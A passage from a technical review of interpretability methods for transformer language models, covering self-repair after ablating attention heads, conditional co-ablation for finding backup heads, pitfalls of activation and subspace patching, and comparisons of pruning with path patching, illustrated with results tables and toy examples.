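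### Rescaling, released suppression and substitution

Part of the recovery comes from the rescaling that Olsson and colleagues noted in the normalisation step before the logits. The step divides the residual stream by a number, S, proportional to its length, and removing a head often lowers S to a smaller value, S′:

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit + change in the head's direct effect)

If the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S / S′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the drop. This explains why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, whose output goes to no other head or MLP.

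They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also limited individual values to between 0 and 100%, and advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

In suppression, by contrast, a later component cancels part of what an earlier one adds to a logit. If the earlier component adds *x* and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, the net contribution is 0.3*x*. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* even though the direct effect was *x*. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this lost subtraction to individual MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, the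 responsible neurons varied by prompt.

The negative name movers do the same in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that they attend to names that earlier heads have copied to the last position, and lower those names' logits. When the name movers are missing, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less.

Backup heads take over the work of heads that have been removed. Rushing and Nanda replaced the backup heads' input with a copy of the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move the name. The two groups may therefore respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally cancel once they have moved the name.

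Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these contributions exactly, using IOI sentences:

fall in logit difference = direct contribution removed − suppression released − response of other heads and MLPs − effect of rescaling

They reduced or zeroed the outputs of heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, aiming to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 each time. For the last column of the table, they kept the retrieval heads ablated and froze the heads that had compensated most at their outputs from the intact run, so that those heads could no longer compensate.

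| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Response of other heads and MLPs | Rescaling | Fall in logit difference | Extra fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 0.145 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 0.101 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 0.381 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 0.840 |
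| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 0.114 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 0.297 |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the 12B model recovered only about a third of it. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the 12B model has less suppression to release. Pruning results from a small model may therefore not carry over to a larger one. When Gupta and colleagues pruned half of each model's heads, repair again declined with size if the masks targeted the most important retrieval heads, but showed no clear trend if the masks were random.

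The larger models still have backup responses. Freezing 34 heads in the 12B model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.297, although the net response of all its remaining non-suppressing heads was only 0.071. Helpful and harmful responses may cancel each other out in the net figure, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

### What the ablation creates and what was already there

Rescaling is a side effect of the ablation, and its size depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation shortened the stream on every token they examined, mean ablation on 98.75%, and resample ablation on 90.66%. Holding S at its value from the intact run prevents rescaling. When Gong and colleagues did this on the IOI task, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, so rescaling explains little of the backup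 response.

Released suppression reflects a connection that was active before the ablation. It isn't redundancy, because no other component takes over what the removed head did. The direct effect overstates what that head added to the answer, and the smaller total effect better estimates the net loss.

The backup response reflects redundancy, but the model uses only part of that redundancy on the intact run. The backups contribute 0.57 before the researcher removes the name movers, and the further 1.11 appears only because of the removal.

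Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is only the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They shifted name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal outputs to their outputs on a sentence with the names exchanged, and measured the contributions of ten heads in layers 10 and 11 at each step. Seven of the ten contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened, and the increase was nearly linear. A head that switched on when the name movers failed should instead show no change at first and then a jump. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope.

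Gong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they turned down all three name movers in steps of a quarter. The average loss from also removing a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.104. Both results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't show that the backups were opposing the answer beforehand, since head B in the toy model also responds linearly without opposing anything. The backups' combined direct contribution was already positive, so released opposition describes the negative name movers better than the backups as a group.

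The two studies also differ on backup head 10.6. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response, while Gong and colleagues saw its direct contribution rise from 0.07 to 0.21. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond and replaced the other two heads' signal instead of deleting it.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation, which finds backup heads by measuring how much each head's importance grows when a known set of heads is removed. On the IOI task, the procedure has five steps.

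1. Choose the primary set, here the three name movers, and record the intact model's logits on 96 sentences.
2. Remove each of the other 141 heads in turn and measure how much the logits change. The measure covers the whole vocabulary and gives more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely.
3. Remove the primary set and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each of the 141 heads again and measure the change from the second baseline.
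5. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The procedure takes 283 evaluations beyond the intact run and needs no gradients or correct answers. It measures only the total of a head's interactions with the primary set.

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and single-head ablation scored 0.603. Eight known backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs, so conditional co-ablation ordered about 1,000 pairs correctly and single-head ablation about 640.

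| Ranking | ROC-AUC | Known backups in the top eight |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
| Best gradient score on the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 | 1 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 | 4 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers, intact model | 0.93 | 3 |

Because only 8 of the 141 heads are known backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place other heads near the top. Four of the top eight heads were not on the published list, although some of them may still help with the repair.

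The labels also favour methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. As a check, Gong and colleagues defined a second set of five weakly contributing heads by their attention, copying and direct effects in the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single-head ablation scored 0.444.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept 16 that were similar to the name movers in which layers they were in, how much damage their removal did and how much it changed the logits. Using these as primary sets gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40.

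They also froze the selected heads to test whether these heads carry out some of the repair. Removing a head deletes both its original contribution and its response to the missing name movers, but freezing it at its intact output prevents only the response. With the name movers missing, freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

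### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an idle head if a researcher looks at each head separately in the intact model. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is working and 0 when it is missing. A backup head *b* and an idle head *n* both have an activation of 1, and the output is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

When *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*. Removing either *b* or *n*, which isn't in the formula, changes nothing, and the output's gradient is zero for both heads. The two heads have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects, so any score calculated from these three must rate them equally. When *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, so removing *b* lowers it from 1 to 0, while removing *n* still has no effect.

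The proof doesn't cover scores based on comparisons between heads or on where heads attend. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' activity scored 0.93 without removing any heads. Ranking them by their attention to the right name scored 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. Real backups are also not perfectly dormant, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

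### How far conditional co-ablation reaches

Conditional co-ablation requires a researcher to already know at least part of the primary set, because the method can't find that set itself. Starting from one name mover was enough to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set did more harm than starting from an incomplete one, lowering the score to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. If an earlier search missed the main heads because their backups hid them, the procedure has no starting point.

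Backup heads are known only for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For a broader test, Gong and colleagues compared the rankings with how much repair each head carried in freezing tests, using four kinds of primary set and three prompt formats. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The average was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads.

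They also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same induction heads with ten random heads. But choosing the ten heads by single-head ablation did even more damage in three models, and choosing them by a gradient score from the intact model did slightly more on average (6.86 times the damage with random heads, against 6.70 for conditional co-ablation).

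## When a patching score misleads: unnatural states, subspaces, approximations and unstable results

Removing a head can activate a backup head, and patching can activate parts of the model that no ordinary prompt activates. A patch that succeeds this way is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Scores can also mislead if the researcher estimates an effect instead of measuring it, uses too few prompts, or keeps training the model afterwards.

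### States that no prompt produces

When a researcher noises one head on an IOI sentence, they replace its output with the output it produces on a different sentence, while the other heads in its layer still process the original. Later layers then receive a sum that may not occur on any real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues call such states divergent representations in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

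Grant and colleagues prove that mixing natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The only regions that avoid this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three common interventions on real models, and each moved activations away from their natural distribution.

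Divergence is harmless to many claims if the later layers don't respond to it. If they read an activation h through a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. An unusually large value is also harmless if later layers use only its sign.

In a harmful case, the patch produces the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. They take the average difference between the A and B inputs and add it to each B input.

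| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first example: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

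Both patches turn a B into an A, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched vector to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs. The sum then falls to 0, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the change. But that nearest mixture is the average of the two A examples, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network doesn't assign this average to class A either. The second patch would also fail this check, even though it works through a unit that natural A inputs use.

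A patch can also look harmless on the tested prompts but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in varied contexts, though no one can test every context.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for patches that the researcher trains. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a patch by using gradient descent to find one or more directions along which patching produces the intended answers. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the patched vector and the average of natural vectors from prompts that have the properties the patch should create. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched vectors closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. In a simulated task, the penalty reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007.

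The remedy doesn't help when a researcher swaps a head's whole output, because there is nothing to train. It also reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden route.

### Testing for hidden routes

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations is a useful warning sign. They gave four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, hidden routes that stayed inactive on every test prompt. Switching the routes off showed exactly which successful patches depended on them.

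On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations were worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from patches that worked through a planted route. Their ROC-AUC scores were 0.21 to 0.46. The planted-route patches were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

In their own test, Liu and Chen record the range of each MLP neuron downstream of the patch on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They then rerun the patched model with every neuron held within its range and measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for routes that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

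In the unmodified models, no success from replacing the whole residual stream vector at one position depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. For the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes did. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of successes through planted routes that kept each neuron in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention.

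### Patching along one direction

A researcher who suspects that a model stores a property, such as the position of a name, along one direction may patch only that direction. If a and b are a component's activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b gives

patched activation = b + ((a − b) · v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching a subspace can produce an effect that patching the whole component would not. For a two-dimensional example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and let later layers read only the second coordinate, which becomes the output.

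| Patched from a into b | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but nothing downstream uses it. The second can affect the output but is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant. A patch along the diagonal direction, which combines the two, measures the difference in the first coordinate and writes part of it into the second, where later layers respond to it.

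MLP layers have room for many such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity can't affect anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the IOI position signal in the layer 8 MLP at "to". This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained another direction in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name.

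| Patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, "readable" means able to affect the layer's output, and in the residual stream it means able to affect the name movers' queries. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its unreadable part, and patching the whole layer slightly *strengthens* the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

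They expect such directions in any idle MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. A researcher looking for what carries a signal between distant layers could therefore find an apparent carrier in every layer between them.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that there is no reason to expect natural activations to lack components in directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction the model uses may also have such a component.

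Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues as an example. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit carries the signal, but patching along the sum of the first two units' directions also changes the output to the new input. Wu and colleagues calculate that the readable part of the third unit's direction transfers only 20% of the effect, so the check would wrongly reject that direction.

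That result depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say would make the problem worse. Rescaling in fact restores the full effect, but for both directions.

| Direction | Whole direction | Readable part, not rescaled | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| First two units together | 100% | 40% | 100% |

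Neither version of the check shows that the network uses the third unit. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so both patches have the same readable part once rescaled. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two roles. The layer 8 result, where patching the whole layer also failed, is stronger evidence.

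Wu and colleagues also object to the metric. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50% without changing any answers. But that example starts from a near tie, whereas the average logit difference on the IOI task is about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% is therefore about 1.6, which is large for one component when several contribute to the same signal.

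Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce an answer seen in training, and may not work for any other fact. In the 2024 conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply.

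The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 (70% of answers changed) and almost none in the MLP (4%). Directions trained separately on each layer 8 head changed no answers, while a direction in the attention layer's combined output changed about 48%.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a direction that can control the output but seems to play no part in normal processing. Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues consider it misleading evidence about the mechanism. The warning from Makelov and colleagues applies to anyone trying to identify a circuit, because a circuit is a claim about what the model does on ordinary prompts.

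Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since no earlier component can bypass a patch there. However, the patch can still act through dormant routes in later layers. Liu and Chen trained DAS in the residual stream of models with planted routes. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those routes, except when the routes kept every neuron in its usual range. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

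### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Dormant routes may also explain why the place where patching locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, changes one MLP layer's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that these edits work whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited layer.

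Makelov and colleagues show that for any one-direction patch in an MLP, there is a weight edit that produces the same output from that layer at the patched token. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were very similar to interventions on a single direction. Removing the unreadable part of that direction reduced the effect to below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore create a new route through a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

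This counts against treating a successful edit as proof that a layer stored the fact, and against choosing a layer to edit solely because patching identified it. It doesn't count against the patching result itself, because patching tests which activations carry the information in the existing model, not which weights can be edited to override it.

### When gradient estimates fail

Attribution patching applies EAP's gradient estimate to whole components instead of edges. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways this estimate can miss important components.

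When attention is saturated, a gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention scores of 10 and 0, so the first token's weight is 0.99995. If a patch lowers that token's score by 15, its weight falls to 0.007. But at the starting point the weight changes by only 0.000045 per unit of score, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.0007, less than a thousandth of the real change. Recalculating the softmax with the patched score avoids this error.

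Effects along different routes can also cancel in a gradient-based estimate. Suppose a component writes a value x that is added directly to the output, and a later component reads x and subtracts x²/2. At x = 1 the two slopes are 1 and −1, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect. But patching x to 0 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. Repeating the estimate with the gradient through the later component blocked would reveal the direct route.

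Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP\*, with one change for each of these problems. They also show how to bound the probability that an important component remains undetected.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a more selective correction. The method estimates every head's effect, uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and adds a second-order term only for the flagged heads. This term accounts for how the gradient changes. In the cancellation example, the method gives the exact answer, −0.5. In the attention example, it predicts a fall of only 0.006, because the curvature is also close to zero at the starting point.

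For large models, the estimate can still be good enough to find the strongest heads. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared the estimate with exact patching for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B.

| Comparison of estimated and exact effects | Result |
|---|---|
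| Correlation of effect sizes | 0.983 |
| Correlation of ranks | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The two correlations probably differ because the first is dominated by a few heads with large effects and the second by thousands with small effects. The estimated top 20 heads included 19 of the correct ones, but the estimated order of the weaker heads is unreliable. A head with a small but real role, like previous-token head 2.2 in the IOI circuit, could easily be misranked. Pinier and colleagues also caution that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy in others.

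A researcher can check an estimate by exactly patching the highest-scoring components and a random sample of low-scoring ones. Checking only the highest-scoring components would reveal false alarms but not components the estimate missed. For a model with about 1,000 heads, patching every head exactly is often practical.

### Results that vary with the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2025) analyzes the variance of EAP-IG. Any average patching score also varies, because it is an estimate from a sample of prompts. Suppose a head's effect averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompt pairs. With 25 pairs, the standard error is also 0.1, so the head could easily appear useless or twice as important as it is. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.01.

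Selecting the highest-scoring heads from a large set and reporting their scores from the same prompts tends to overstate their effects. Even if none of 144 heads had any effect, the highest score would average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With 5,120 heads, it would average about 3.7. Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts removes this bias.

To measure how stable a circuit is, the researcher can draw new samples from the original prompts with replacement, rerun the whole search on each sample, and record the proportion of runs in which each component appears. If the prompts come from a few templates, as in the IOI dataset, the researcher should also resample whole templates. Otherwise the test shows only whether the result stays the same when the names change.

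Patching results also vary when the directions are trained. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training prompts contain few names, so they tested on new names and templates. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and random seed on a different GPU, and some of their detection scores for successful patches changed by up to 0.21.

### Circuits that change with further training

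A stable result applies only to the weights the researcher tested. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten epochs and identified the circuit for each task repeatedly during training. They measured how much a circuit had changed by summing the absolute changes in the effects of all its connections.

Training changed the circuits substantially, and it changed attention components much more than MLP components. Even on a gender task where the model started with over 85% accuracy, training replaced many of the critical components. Circuits also changed on tasks the model had fully mastered before training.

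Some of the measured drift in attention circuits may be sampling variation. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found from two random subsets of the data at the same stage of training, and attention circuits matched less closely than MLP circuits did. Two noisy estimates will differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the difference between circuits from separate samples at one stage is the right baseline for measuring drift.

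These changes matter to researchers who locate a skill's components and then train only those, because freezing everything else may prevent the skill from moving to components that would work better. Chen and colleagues attribute the apparent success of this approach largely to tasks that rely on factual knowledge in MLP layers, where circuits move least. Researchers therefore have to repeat the patching after further training before relying on the same circuit, although the results don't show that it was wrong for the original model.

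## Comparing and checking the circuits that pruning and patching return

Pruning and path patching usually return different sets of heads for the same task. Andersen and colleagues compared these sets on five tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the tasks were the IOI and year tasks. In the other three, the model had to match a pronoun to a name, complete a name it had already seen (induction), or supply the next argument in a Python function's documentation (docstring).

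### FLAP, contrastive FLAP and path patching

FLAP's scores, which combine the sizes of a head's weights and activations, use only the clean prompts. Andersen and colleagues also built a contrastive version that uses the corrupted prompts as well:

score = |W| × ‖X_clean − X_corrupted‖

Here W is a weight, X holds the activations that the weight multiplies, and double bars mean vector length. A head whose activations are the same on both prompts scores zero. The published pseudocode instead scores the clean and corrupted prompts separately, then subtracts one score from the other. If the weight is 1 and an activation changes from 3 to −3, the formula gives 6 and the pseudocode gives 0.

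For path patching, Andersen and colleagues automated the backward search from the logits. A sender joins the circuit if its effect exceeds the average by more than K standard deviations and the largest effect in that round passes a fixed minimum. They tried 16 combinations of the two thresholds and generally chose the smallest circuit that kept about 75% of the model's logit difference. To measure this percentage, they set every head outside the circuit to its corrupted output and left the MLP layers running.

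The table gives the results for GPT-2 small. "Shared" is the number of heads that a pruned circuit has in common with the path-patching circuit.

| Task | Path patching | FLAP | Contrastive FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 heads, 97% | 49 heads, 94%, 17 shared | 22 heads, 67%, 16 shared |
| Year | 8 heads, 80% | 16 heads, 8%, 3 shared | 31 heads, 69%, 7 shared |
| Pronoun | 5 heads, 75% | 35 heads, 33%, 3 shared | 29 heads, 32%, 4 shared |
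| Induction | 22 heads, 93% | 9 heads, 49%, 3 shared | 45 heads, 89%, 20 shared |
| Docstring | 46 heads, 65% | 23 heads, 36%, about 17 shared | 52 heads, 69%, 33 shared |

These results are the basis for Andersen and colleagues' claim that pruning can't replace path patching, partly because it ignores how heads interact.

### How much of the gap comes from the score

Both versions of FLAP give each head a single number, so neither measures interactions. Any improvement from FLAP to contrastive FLAP must therefore come from making that number specific to the task. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B, this change removed nearly the whole gap.

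| Method | Heads kept, of 784 | Performance | Share of path-patching heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | 221 | 73% | – |
| FLAP | 195 | 9% | 41% |
| Contrastive FLAP | 219 | 71% | 55% |

The contrastive circuit is almost the same size as the path-patching circuit and performs almost as well, yet they share only 122 heads. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 62. Quite different sets of heads can therefore reproduce the behaviour about equally well, so a pruned circuit isn't necessarily wrong if it lacks heads that path patching found.

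Andersen and colleagues enlarged the pruned circuits in GPT-2 small until they matched path patching's performance. On average, FLAP then kept about 79 heads and contrastive FLAP about 46, compared with 20 in the path-patching circuits. Contrastive FLAP's task-specific score therefore closed a little over half of the gap in circuit size. Some of the remaining difference may come from a coarse search, because the pruning levels were 10 percentage points apart, or about 14 heads.

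On induction, FLAP's 9-head circuit recovered 14% of the path-patching heads, and contrastive FLAP's 45-head circuit recovered 91%. Nine heads could have recovered at most 41%, so a fairer comparison is how far each method can prune before it loses half of the path-patching heads. FLAP reached that point with about 27 heads left and contrastive FLAP with about 19. But on the IOI task, ordinary FLAP did slightly better by this measure.

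Path patching is also an unstable reference. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the 16 threshold settings gave circuits ranging from 13 heads with 27% performance to 115 heads with 114%. On induction, half of the settings gave 8 heads with 49% performance, close in size and performance to the FLAP circuit that seemed to have missed most of the mechanism.

The path-patching thresholds are also stricter for early senders. Andersen and colleagues raise K by 2/√(l × H), where l is the sender's layer and H is the number of heads per layer. In GPT-2 small, this adds 0.58 standard deviations in the first layer and 0.17 in the last. The reference will therefore tend to leave out weak early heads, such as previous-token head 2.2 in the IOI circuit, so comparing pruning with it can't show that pruning is worse at finding distant steps.

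On the docstring task, the contrastive circuit lacks 13 of the 46 reference heads but performs better than the reference. Contrastive FLAP outperformed path patching in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task, each time with more heads. Path patching generally finds smaller circuits, but no experiment isolated interactions as the reason.

Andersen and colleagues therefore use pruning as a first stage. Accelerated Path Patching merges the circuits from both versions of FLAP and runs path patching only on the merged set. The merged set includes the circuit from ordinary FLAP because some heads matter to a task even though they behave similarly on both prompts. The merging step removed an average of 56% of the heads, and the whole procedure took 60–93% less time than ordinary path patching. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 large, it returned 23 heads with 80% performance, whereas ordinary path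 patching returned 73 heads with 74%. But path patching can't recover a head that pruning has discarded. On the IOI task in the same model, the merged set contained only 53% of the reference heads, and the final circuit reached 68% performance, compared with 93% for the reference.

### Learning the whole set together

A learned mask doesn't need to score each component separately. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1, and each receiver gets the following input:

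sum over senders of [z × current output + (1 − z) × corrupted output]

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective combines the KL divergence from the full model's predictions with a term that pushes the proportion of removed edges towards a rising target. After training, a threshold rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

The method accounts for joint effects because the gradient for each mask depends on the current values of all the others. When two heads can substitute for each other and both are present, closing one mask slightly may not change the output. Once one mask has closed, closing the other does change the output, so the gradient acts to keep it open.

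A toy example shows which combination training should favour. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each head kept. The last column adds a penalty of 0.5 if the heads not kept are enough to do the task.

| Heads kept | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | Either is enough, with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| One | **0.1** | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

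When both heads are needed, keeping both gives the lowest total penalty of any choice, including those that give the wrong answer. When either head is enough, as with an OR gate, the penalty is lowest if only one is kept.

The size penalty also makes pruning less likely to keep long mechanisms. If the penalty is instead 0.4 per head, keeping a three-step chain adds 1.2 to the loss, which is more than a wrong answer adds, so pruning removes the whole chain. It would keep a single head with the same effect on the answer, because that head adds only 0.4. Edge Pruning uses a target size instead of a fixed penalty, but a longer chain still uses up more of the allowed edges.

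On an IOI dataset with 30 templates, Edge Pruning found much more faithful circuits in GPT-2 small than ACDC or edge attribution patching (EAP). Lower divergence means a more faithful circuit. Each circuit in the table kept about 3.4% of the edges, and each search used 200 examples.

| Method | KL divergence from the model | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
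| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |

The three methods were closer on a single-template version of the task and on the pronoun task. All masks train together, so the search is also practical for large models. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning kept 1,041 of 3.9 million edges for a task that involved evaluating logical expressions. The circuit was 79% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model.

Repeated runs with 12 random seeds produced different but similarly good circuits. Each circuit's divergence on IOI was between about 0.27 and 0.31, and any two circuits shared roughly 68–78% of their edges. As the toy example suggests, some edges may be interchangeable. A further test removed single edges from both the circuit and the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered only to the circuit. This would happen if the full model had backups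 that the circuit lacked.

### Making the circuit include its substitutes

The extra cost in the toy example's last column represents an addition by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, to the training objective:

total loss = faithfulness loss + a × completeness loss + b × size penalty

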